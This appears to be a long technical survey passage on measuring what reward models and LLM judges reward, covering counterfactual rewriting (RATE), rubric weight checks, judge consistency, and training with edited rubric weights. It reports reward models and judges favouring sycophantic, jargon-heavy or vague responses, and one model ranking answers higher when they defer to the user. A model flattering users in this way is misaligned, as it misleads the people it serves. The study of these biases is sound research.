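Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to do this with a language model as the editor. They treat an attribute W as either present (1) or absent (0) and aim to estimate its average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of one response that differ only in the attribute. The simplest estimate is the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of responses without it, but this has the same weakness as the regression without depth.

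Comparing each response with a rewritten version is better, but the rewriter changes more than the attribute being tested. The researchers used GPT-4o, which tends to tidy the formatting and make the tone slightly more formal. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. If a reward model gives tidy text higher scores, a rewrite can gain points that have nothing to do with the attribute.

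RATE corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite back and comparing the two rewrites. Let Re(y, w) be response y rewritten so that W = w. The estimated effect for one response is

- if it has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if it lacks the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

GPT-4o wrote both texts in each comparison, so its usual tidying should affect both scores equally and cancel out. Averaging the score differences over all responses gives the average treatment effect (ATE). The researchers also report separate averages for responses that had the attribute and responses that lacked it, because removing the attribute may lower the score more than adding it raises the score. If 600 responses have an average effect of 0.05 and 400 have an average effect of 0.10, the ATE is 0.07.

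One of the paper's examples is a short forum answer about solid-state drives. ArmoRM, the reward model with prompt-dependent weights, scored it 0.1339. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.1735, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.1633. Comparing the longer version with the original suggests that length added about 0.040, but comparing it with the shortened version suggests about 0.010.

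The paper reports scores for eight randomly chosen forum answers. Comparing rewrites with the originals gives an average length effect of 0.019, and the effect is positive for all eight answers. Comparing rewrites with each other gives an average of 0.002, and the effect is negative for three answers. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from the rewriting.

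### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average and approach the true effect as the data grow, given two main assumptions. One is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

Z stands for features that rewriting does not change, such as the topic, and ξ for features it may change by accident, such as wording. The other assumption is that these accidental changes come from the same distribution in every rewrite, regardless of the original text or the direction in which the attribute changes. R₂ then has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels and leaves R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z).

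The assumption about accidental changes can easily fail. Suppose GPT-4o lengthens answers by explaining more and shortens them by cutting explanations. If the longer rewrite has one more unit of length and 0.6 more units of depth than the shorter one, RATE gives length an effect of 0.4, just as the biased regression did. Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that GPT-4o makes whether it is lengthening or shortening an answer.

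The researchers tested RATE on a case where they could be fairly sure of the answer. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, because an accurate classifier shouldn't call a film review more positive just for being longer. They then drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long; in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The simple comparison showed a growing effect of length even though the classifier hadn't changed, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

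A similar test with ArmoRM used 5,148 responses and made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The simple estimate of helpfulness's effect rose with the correlation, while RATE's stayed nearly constant and was steadier than the estimate from single rewrites. The true effect was unknown, so the test shows only that RATE's estimate is stable, not that it is accurate, because an error common to every rewrite would also be stable.

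On real reward models, the simple comparison appeared to overstate how much FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 rewards length. Developers had built another model, OffsetBias, to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases. RATE's estimates suggest that the developers removed the length bias but also made the model penalise complexity, which a check on length alone would have missed. RATE is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

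To turn RATE's output into a trade-off rate, an investigator also has to measure how much the rewriting changed the attribute, because "longer" has no fixed size. If the longer versions are on average 120 words longer and score 0.24 higher, each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the score. If correcting one factual error raises the score by 0.6, the correction is worth as much as 300 extra words.

### Comparing the effect with people's preferences

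A causal effect shows what a grader rewards, but not whether people would reward it too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's rewriting procedure to test this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of responses to 100 questions, in which one response had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

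The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. A strong preference for a feature wasn't always a fault. The models favoured the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

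All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. Annotators had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response used it, and the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one had it. A reward model might turn a slight tendency like the one for jargon into a much stronger preference, though these counts don't prove that this happened.

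The study measures only how often a model prefers a version, so a reward model that scores every vague answer 0.01 points higher would get the same result as one that scores every vague answer 2 points higher.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

Editing can also test criteria that nobody listed in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models read two responses and propose qualities that could explain why a reward model scored one higher. It then added each quality to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, adding the quality should raise the reward and removing it should lower the reward.

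Most proposals failed at least one test. With FsfairX as the reward model, GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests 35.6% of the time. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to favour proposals that had passed, which raised its pass rate from 32.3% to 48.4%. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 48% across three reward models and all the methods they compared. Yet explanations from the trained Qwen3-4B scored 91.6% on a separate measure of how well they predicted FsfairX's preferences, so an explanation can predict a choice without naming something that changes the reward in both directions.

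Some of the failures may come from the rewriting. He and colleagues compared each edited response with its original, without rewriting it back. If their rewriter's tidying raised every score, additions would pass too easily and removals would fail too often. Requiring both to pass guards against accepting a wrong explanation because of this bias, but it can also lead to rejecting a correct one.

### When criterion scores predict the total but don't drive it

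LLM judges often report a score for each trait along with an overall score, which makes it look as if they built the total from the parts. Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether they do. They combined four models, three prompts and four datasets covering summaries, dialogue and essays, and asked four questions:

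- Can a combination of the trait scores reconstruct the overall score?
- Is that combination stable, and does it resemble the one people use?
- Do the trait scores provide real diagnostic information?
- Do the scores respond when someone deliberately makes one trait worse?

Trait scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in overall scores, but the judges' ranking of the traits by importance had little in common with people's. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Without ties, a τ of 0.20 means that judges and people agree on which trait matters more in 60% of trait pairs, and −0.07 means they agree in about 47%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

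The degradation test showed that a total can be easy to reconstruct from trait scores even when the judge isn't sensitive to the individual traits. The halo effect could produce this result. If a judge's total is just its general impression of an essay, and each of five trait scores is that impression plus an independent error with half the impression's variance, the trait scores together explain 91% of the variance in the total. But making the essay's organisation worse without changing the impression wouldn't lower the total.

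Bhat and Varma report that the rubric's layout affected how judges combined traits far more than the choice of model did. The structure imposed by the task explained 38.4% of the variance, and the model explained 2.2%. The size of this gap depends on which models and rubrics they compared, since four similar models would differ little under any rubric. The result is compatible with the large differences between judges that Cao and colleagues found, because those judges all used the same list of attributes. Weights fitted under one rubric may not apply to the same judge under another.

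The low agreement with people is harder to interpret, because collinearity can make the order of importance partly random for both judges and people. That would push τ towards zero even if their priorities were similar. Collinearity wouldn't explain a weak response to deliberate damage, so the degradation test is the stronger evidence.

Another way to test a judge is to keep the response fixed and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, using Mistral-7B to rewrite each criterion to require the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. The paper counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, which may be too strict. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics fails both a criterion that requires recommending them and one that requires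 advising against them. Still, such cases would have to be very common to explain all the unchanged verdicts.

### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also use edited responses to change what a reward model rewards. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that adds two kinds of response pairs to ordinary preference data. To make causal pairs, a language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as factuality, and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

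Neutral pairs teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences. The obvious way to make one is to paraphrase an answer, but paraphrasing can accidentally change its content. Crome instead takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a neutral pair is

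−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The usual Bradley–Terry loss still applies to preference pairs, including the causal ones.

The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce reliance on irrelevant features.

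| Training method | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and model type, but it did worse on the harder chat questions in three of them. The researchers also tested on reWordBench, which makes changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. For the model in the table, Crome was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by 19.78% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.54% for RRM, so it remained sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

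Training on causal pairs alone worked less well than training that also included any of the neutral pairs the researchers tried. Teaching a reward model to value factuality evidently doesn't stop it from rewarding style, so developers also have to train it not to reward style.

These results don't show that Crome gives criteria the right weights. A causal pair labels the more factual answer as better but doesn't specify by how much, and the benchmarks test only which answer scores higher. A reward model could therefore change its score in the right direction after every edit to a single quality and still give factuality an unintended weight relative to relevance. The language model that lists the qualities also determines what counts as relevant.

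Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the error in the estimated weights grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant features. But the proof assumes that changing a relevant quality doesn't change any irrelevant one. Making an answer deeper usually makes it longer, which violates that assumption. The neutral pairs are partly meant to deal with such cases.

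Bharadwaj and colleagues took a more targeted approach, training reward models to reject versions of a response with too much of a known bias. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their RewardBench performance stayed about the same. Developers have to name the bias first with this method, but not with Crome.

### What rewriting can't isolate

A rewrite rarely changes only one attribute of an answer. One of Reber and colleagues' examples is an answer listing what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" prepare someone for. Asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to," and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it back raised the score to 0.109. RATE would count the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the edit also changed what the answer claimed about the degree, and double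 rewriting can't separate the two effects.

If investigators can measure the side effects, they can allow for them. Suppose one set of edits adds 1 unit of length and 0.6 units of depth and raises the score by 0.4. Another adds 0.5 units of length and 1 unit of depth and raises it by 0.55. Under the linear rule,

w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.4 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.55

The solution is 0.1 for length and 0.5 for depth, the true weights from the earlier example. This works only if the investigator has measured every change that affects the score. Otherwise, the estimates again have omitted-variable bias. But two versions of one answer usually have fewer differences to check than answers by different writers.

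Some attributes do not correspond to a single edit. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response and asking for one with more relevant information are different interventions. Two investigators could therefore report different effects of helpfulness and both be right about the edits they made. For broad attributes, it is safer to report the rewriting instructions with the effect, or to test narrower qualities such as whether the answer includes the steps the user needs.

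The attribute may also not apply to the text. When GPT-4o had to add a sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it, "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size." Other failures come from how the rewriter behaves. GPT-4o often answered questions that it was supposed to rewrite, and models with safety training tend to avoid making a response less helpful. If the rewriter changes the attribute too little, the measured effect will be too small. The researchers also didn't show the rewriter the user's prompt, which makes it hard to judge what would help that user.

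Finally, rewritten responses may differ from those the grader normally scores. Reber and colleagues found that scores for double rewrites were distributed differently from scores for the originals. This does no harm if the reward is a sum of separate parts. But if length affects the reward only when an answer is badly formatted, tidy rewrites will show almost no length effect even though the effect is large in messy originals. How much this matters depends on where the reward model will be used. GPT-4o's rewrites are a poor substitute for forum posts, but they may be closer to the responses a reward model scores during training, which also come from a language model. Investigators who want to predict the effects of training should start from responses written by the model being trained, and repeat the test as those responses change.

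## How are recovered weights checked against stated goals?

Fitted weights and edited responses show what a grader rewards. An investigator can check whether its designers wanted that only if their goal is precise enough for the results to contradict it. Reward models and judging rubrics both need this check. As OpenAI points out, reward models can pick up sycophancy and stylistic preferences that nobody intended, while designers usually calibrate rubrics against only a small set of human preferences.

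Measuring agreement with preference labels can't replace checking the recovered weights against the stated goals. When Cao and colleagues added criteria to a judge's prompt, for example, its accuracy rose but its fitted weights moved further from the target.

### Turning a goal into a test

A goal such as "accuracy matters most" is too vague to test against recovered weights. Designers can make a goal testable by stating it as the sign of a weight, an order or ratio of weights, or a veto.

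| Form | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Flattery should never raise a score | A positive weight on flattery |
| Order | Correcting an error should count for more than adding 100 words | A larger weight per 100 words than per corrected error |
| Ratio | One accuracy point is worth two completeness points | A trade-off rate clearly different from 2 |
| Veto | An unsafe response should never beat a safe one | Any pair where the grader prefers the unsafe response |

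A goal about a weight's sign is the easiest to check because the sign doesn't depend on units. The order of weights does depend on units, so a goal such as "accuracy should outweigh length" can't be checked until the designers specify how much accuracy is being compared with how much length. A veto has no weight to compare, so the investigator has to look for violations. If a random sample of 300 relevant pairs contains none, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs.

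The next step is to put both sets of weights in the same units. Suppose the designers of the toy grader stated weights of 0.6 per accuracy point and 0.3 per completeness point, and an investigator reports standardised coefficients of 0.30 and 0.45. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and completeness 1.5 points, the recovered weights per point are 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.45/1.5 = 0.3. These match the stated weights, even though the standardised coefficients are in the opposite order. When the data are choices, the investigator should compare only the ratios of the weights.

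Before comparing recovered weights with stated ones, the investigator should check whether the criteria predict the grader's verdicts on new data. If they predict poorly, the recovered weights describe only a small part of what the grader does, even if they match the stated ones.

The investigator can usefully test whether the stated values lie within the uncertainty of the fitted ones only after that. For a stated ratio of 2, the test is whether w₁ − 2w₂ could be zero. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.50 for accuracy and 0.35 for completeness, so the difference is −0.20. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.93 and each weight has a standard error of 0.136, as in the earlier example of collinearity, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.59. The interval includes zero, so the test does not reject the stated ratio, but it also does not reject a ratio of one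 half, which reverses the designers' priorities.

If the investigator makes the criteria vary independently across the comparisons, the standard errors fall to 0.05. The same fitted weights now rule out a ratio of one half but still barely allow a ratio of 2. A pass therefore means little unless the investigator also reports which other goals would have passed. Designers can make the test stricter by choosing a tolerance in advance, such as any ratio between 1.5 and 3, and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside it.

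### Do people know their own weights?

The comparison assumes that the stated goal correctly describes what the designers want. Psychologists who studied human judges found reasons to doubt this. In many policy-capturing studies, researchers asked people to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance, then compared these stated weights with weights fitted to the same people's judgments. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and concluded that people overestimate their reliance on minor cues and underestimate their reliance on a few major ones. A person who reports weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 might have fitted weights closer to 70, 20, 8 and 2.

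Later researchers disputed how poor this self-knowledge is. In 1989 and 1992 studies, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people several sets of fitted weights, including their own. Many could pick out their own set, even though stated weights had seemed to show little insight. People may therefore know more about their priorities than they can express by dividing points.

Some of the mismatch may also come from the fitted weights, which are imprecise when cues are correlated and depend on the cases in the study. A house buyer who says price matters most could be right even if price barely affects her choices among ten houses that cost about the same. She is describing the rate at which she trades price against other features, while a standardised coefficient is closer to a measure of how much price influenced her choices among those houses.

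This matters for graders because a reward model could reproduce its designers' choices and still contradict their list of weights. To find out whether the list or the grader is wrong, the investigator can have the designers judge the same conflicting pairs as the grader, then fit weights to both sets of judgments. If the grader's weights match those fitted to the designers' choices but not the stated ones, the designers should reconsider their list. Reilly and Doherty's results suggest that the investigator could also show designers several sets of weights, with the verdicts each would produce, and ask which set they endorse.

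### Do a rubric's weights match expert judgment?

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, developed measures that check a rubric's stated weights before any grader uses them. Their starting point is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. Each member of a panel of N experts says whether a criterion is essential. If nₑ of them say yes, the ratio is

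CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if every expert calls the criterion essential and −1 if none does. With five experts, three "essential" votes give 0.2 and two give −0.2.

Ordering calibration is the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and these ratios. It is positive if the rubric tends to put more weight on the criteria that more experts call essential. Failure score retention is the highest score a response can get if it fails one criterion that most of the panel considers essential and meets all the others. When every weight is positive, this is 1 minus the smallest share of the total weight that any one essential criterion has.

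For example, a medical rubric might have these weights:

| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | 0.10 | 5 |
| Follows the treatment guideline | 0.30 | 4 |
| Has a suitable length | 0.20 | 2 |
| Has a clear layout | 0.40 | 1 |

The ordering calibration is −0.8, and a response with the wrong diagnosis can still score 0.90.

Aich and colleagues applied the measures to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks, one of professional tasks and one of command-line tasks. They could not calculate ordering calibration for 12 of the rubrics, because the panel gave every criterion in them the same rating. For the other 48, ordering calibration averaged 0.195 and was negative in 10 cases. Failure score retention averaged 0.950.

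GPT-5.5 played all five personas on the panel, so a negative value means that a rubric's human author disagreed with one language model about what is essential. The measure can't show which of them was right. The votes also don't measure how much each criterion should count, and two criteria with five votes each could deserve very different weights.

Chance could explain many of the negative values. The reported test statistic implies that ordering calibration had a standard deviation of about 0.30 across the rubrics. In a rubric with a dozen criteria, a rank correlation varies by about that much even when the two rankings are unrelated. If every rubric had the same weak underlying correlation of 0.195 and the measured values varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.30, about 12 of the 48 would be negative.

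Failure score retention depends heavily on the number of criteria. A rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, at least one of them essential, always scores 0.95. On average, failing one essential criterion lowers the score only slightly in these rubrics, but this may be due more to long lists of criteria than to badly chosen weights.

The measures respond to deliberate damage to a rubric's weights. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to others, ordering calibration fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest level of damage, and failure score retention rose from 0.956 to 0.996 at the most severe level. Of 17 other measures of rubric quality, 16 showed no significant change, because they don't take the weights into account. Reviewing the wording of a rubric's criteria can't reveal bad weights.

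### Do the criteria explain the verdicts?

Even a well-weighted rubric may have little effect on a judge. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a public chatbot site. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. The researchers had judges use a single response to score five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and give an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

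They then measured schematic adherence, the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. If fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the criterion scores in judgment i and oᵢ is the verdict, the simpler of their two models is

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

The other model adds the square of each criterion score and the product of every pair, giving it 20 coefficients besides the constant. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two models' R² values, where R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the total squared variation in the verdicts. The table shows the variation left unexplained.

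| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The ranges come from two sets of compared models. Adding the squares and products reduced the unexplained share by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, so simple curves and interactions don't account for the rest.

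These results are surprising because the prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count before giving a verdict. A judge that wrote down five scores and then weighed them would have a high R². For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, comparing fitted weights with stated ones would be nearly pointless, because even if they matched perfectly, the weights would explain only about a tenth of the variation in its verdicts.

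Comparing individual weights would be difficult for the other judges as well, because the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged across the four judges, were above 0.93. The criteria are almost a single measurement, so it isn't possible to tell from the data how much each one counts.

Neither problem is visible in the benchmark's published rankings. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to produce an Elo-style rating for each language model. After this conversion, the R² was about 0.998. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ratings look stable because the conversion hides uncertainty in the judgments.

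Averaging can explain much of this increase. Suppose a judge's verdicts have a variance of 1. Consistent differences between models, which the criteria capture, account for 0.1, and noise that is independent across questions accounts for 0.9. The criteria then explain 10% of the variance in individual verdicts. Averaging over 500 questions reduces the noise variance to 0.9/500 = 0.0018, so the criteria explain 0.1/0.1018, or 98%, of the variance in the averaged scores.

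Averaging over many verdicts can make a ranking of models reliable even if the criteria explain few of the individual verdicts. This helps little when a developer uses the same judge as a reward, because training responds to individual verdicts. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent hidden preference. If the models with the best criterion scores also write most confidently, a judge that rewards confidence would produce nearly the same ranking as one that follows the rubric.

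### Is unexplained variance hidden bias?

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, interpret the unexplained variance as "implicit bias" from factors outside the rubric. They convert it to a sensitivity:

S = √(1 − R²)

The ratio of the standard deviation of the unexplained part to that of the verdicts is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and up to 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

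However, unexplained variance also includes random noise. If a judge gives the same pair a different verdict on a second run, no criterion could explain the change. An investigator can separate this noise from consistent but unexplained variance by repeating the judgments. If verdicts from two runs have a correlation of ρ, the random share of the variance is 1 − ρ, and the consistent but unexplained share is ρ − R². The table shows two hypothetical judges with the same schematic adherence.

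| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the criteria (R²) | 40% | 40% |
| Correlation between runs (ρ) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Consistent but unexplained | 55% | 15% |
| Random | 5% | 45% |

Judge A's scores probably depend on something the rubric leaves out, so its designers should look for a missing criterion. Judge B's scores need averaging over several runs. Both judges have a sensitivity S of 0.77, so S doesn't distinguish them.

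Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar measured random variation by running each judge five times, but they included it in their estimates of bias instead of subtracting it. The benchmark may add more noise, since it records "no preference" whenever it can't extract an answer from the judge's output.

The subtraction can understate the hidden part if the criterion scores and the verdict come from the same run, because random variation in that run can shift both and raise R². The criterion scores should therefore come from a separate run. If the judge's settings make its output nearly deterministic, repeated runs will agree even on arbitrary verdicts, so the investigator should also vary details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the responses.

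Even the consistent part isn't necessarily bias, because errors in the criterion scores leave some of a criterion's real effect unexplained. The judge may also be responding to a legitimate quality missing from the rubric. For example, Cao and colleagues' strongest judge lost accuracy on questions with objective answers when a weighted sum of attributes replaced its own verdicts.

The paper's remedy, bias-bounded evaluation, limits how much an irrelevant change can affect the scores. It aims to ensure that a change such as reformatting a response moves the list of scores by more than a distance τ with a probability of at most δ. To do this, it pulls every score toward a central value and then adds random noise:

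new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × centre + noise

In the paper, α must be below τ/(S√(2/δ)), so a more sensitive judge needs a smaller α. With τ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and S = 0.95, the limit is 0.037, so the scores keep less than 4% of their original spread before the noise is added. The correlation with the original rankings was between 61% and 99% across judges and types of bias.

Shrinking every score by the same factor makes it harder to read too much into small differences between scores, but it leaves the trade-off rates unchanged. A judge that gives length five times the intended weight would still do so afterwards. The guarantee also covers only the biases that the researchers measured and others no larger than those.

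### Why do other studies find a better fit?

The criteria explained far more of the variance in Bhat and Varma's tests, and nearly all of it for most of Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry questions. The figure for GPT-4o-mini, 73.8%, is close to Bhat and Varma's lowest, 75.5%, so the difference comes mainly from the other judges.

How the graders worked probably explains part of this. The chemistry assistants were probably adding up points, while the judges on Arena-Hard Auto had no formula to follow.

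R² also depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose a judge's verdict is a weighted sum plus noise with a variance of 1. Among essays that range from poor to excellent, the weighted sum might have a variance of 9, which gives an R² of 90%. If the same judge, with the same weights and noise, compares answers of similar quality, the weighted sum might have a variance of 0.5, and R² falls to 33%. The questions on Arena-Hard Auto are difficult, but its results also include some very weak models, so it isn't obvious how much this affects R² there.

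A high R² can also be misleading, because the halo effect can produce one even if the judge never weighed the traits.

No single R² is therefore the threshold for an adequate grader. A better standard is the grader's repeatability. If two runs of the grader correlate at 0.55, an R² of 0.50 means that the criteria explain nearly everything that could be explained. If the runs correlate at 0.98, the same R² means that nearly half of the variation is repeatable but not explained by the criteria.

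### From a constitution to a set of weights

Gaebler and colleagues carried out the whole process from written goals to trained models. Claude Opus 4.7 divided Anthropic's constitution into sections and wrote rubric items for each. Every item has a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. The researchers wanted each item to describe one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. They therefore scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, and split an item on political balance into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments.

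Sycophancy needed different scoring because praise may be deserved. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a new response, and measured how much closer the original response's judgment was to what the user wanted to hear.

The researchers fitted weights for only 89 of the rubric's 329 items. They kept items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of responses, along with any items they planned to adjust. This makes estimation easier, but a rule that applies to one response in a thousand would get no weight, even if the constitution treats it as absolute.

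They worked with three language models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the whole constitution and picked the best of several responses to a prompt, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. The researchers fitted the weights with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The probability of picking response y from those remaining is

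P(y) = exp(R(y)) / (sum of exp(R) over the remaining responses)

where R is the weighted sum of the 89 item scores.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen, and positive for Gemma. Checking the sign was enough to show that Gemma tended to rank responses higher when they deferred to the user's opinion, even though it was given the constitution.

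The paper gives only the sign of this weight, with no standard error. Each model supplied 800 rankings, or about 3,200 successive choices, which is not many for estimating 89 weights. Cao and colleagues' weights replicated poorly when they were estimated from a single dataset of similar size. Checking many signs also produces false alarms. If all 89 weights were truly zero, a one-sided 5% test on each would make four or five appear to have the wrong sign.

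To prevent such errors, the researchers also fitted a version that allowed no negative weights on desirable behaviours and no positive weights on undesirable ones. Models trained with the two versions behaved similarly. The constraint is a sensible safeguard for a reward, but an auditor should use the unconstrained fit, because the constraint would have hidden Gemma's preference for sycophancy.

### Training models on edited weights

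The researchers then tested what happens when developers change a weight. For each prompt, they selected the candidate response with the highest reward under the edited weights, then trained the model to produce the selected responses. Prompts, candidates and training settings stayed the same, so only the weights differed.

For sycophancy, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R′ = R − β × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence)

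Performative independence means bending away from the user's opinion to seem independent. σ is the standard deviation of the original reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose σ is 0.5, a flattering response has a reward of 1.0 and a sycophancy score of 2, and an honest response has a reward of 0.4 and scores 0 for both sycophancy and performative independence. With β = 0.5, the flattering response still has the higher reward, 0.5 to 0.4. With β = 1, its reward falls to 0 and the honest response ranks first.

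In a test, the trained models rated the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger sycophancy penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because errors in the sycophancy scores can let a sycophantic response through however strong the penalty is.

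The political test used 2,000 questions on 25 topics, with seven topics, including abortion and guns, kept out of training. The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, then did the reverse. Another model, gpt-5.6-luna, rated the responses from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). All three models' responses shifted in the intended direction, including on the excluded topics. Gemma and Qwen reached or exceeded both ends of the range found among existing models.

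In the helpfulness test, the researchers raised the weights of four helpfulness items and left the weights on harm unchanged. Responses became both more helpful and more harmful, partly because the researchers had chosen prompts for which the more helpful of two existing responses was also less safe. On everyday requests, the same change in weights might cause much less harm.

The two adjustments were mostly independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, especially a version of Gemma that the researchers had pushed strongly in the conservative direction. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, though some trained models scored below the originals.

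The last experiment tested whether a rubric limits the damage from biased labels. A model recommended one of two jobs to a person, where women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. To bias the labels, the researchers reversed each preference that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. Before any reversals, 52–58% of the preferences matched the stereotype, depending on the model, and at a probability of 1 all of them did.

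Language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as label bias increased, and the effect spread to film recommendations. With the rubric-based reward, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little. The rubric's discrimination item measures whether the model treats people differently, but not which group benefits, so no weight on that item can reward stereotypes specifically.

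However, the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the ordinary reward models. The researchers fine-tuned them on 400 job preferences, all subject to the reversals. They fitted the rubric's weights to 200 such preferences and the unchanged rankings from the other three tests, so the altered labels made up only about 6% of the choices. Some of the rubric's stability may come from this dilution. The same limit on what a rubric can learn could also prevent it from learning a legitimate preference that it omits.

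### What the training test adds

Training on edited weights tests whether an item's label describes what its weight will encourage, which a regression can't do. If the sycophancy item had measured politeness instead of sycophancy, penalising it would have made the models curt without closing the gap in their ratings. The effects also appeared in new responses on unfamiliar topics, and a different model judged the results for politics, helpfulness and harm.

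A model's response to an edited reward is weaker evidence about the original weights. Because the researchers added the change themselves, the edited reward would push a model in the intended direction even if the baseline weights were inaccurate. For example, reducing sycophancy with a penalty doesn't confirm that Gemma's original weight on sycophancy was positive.

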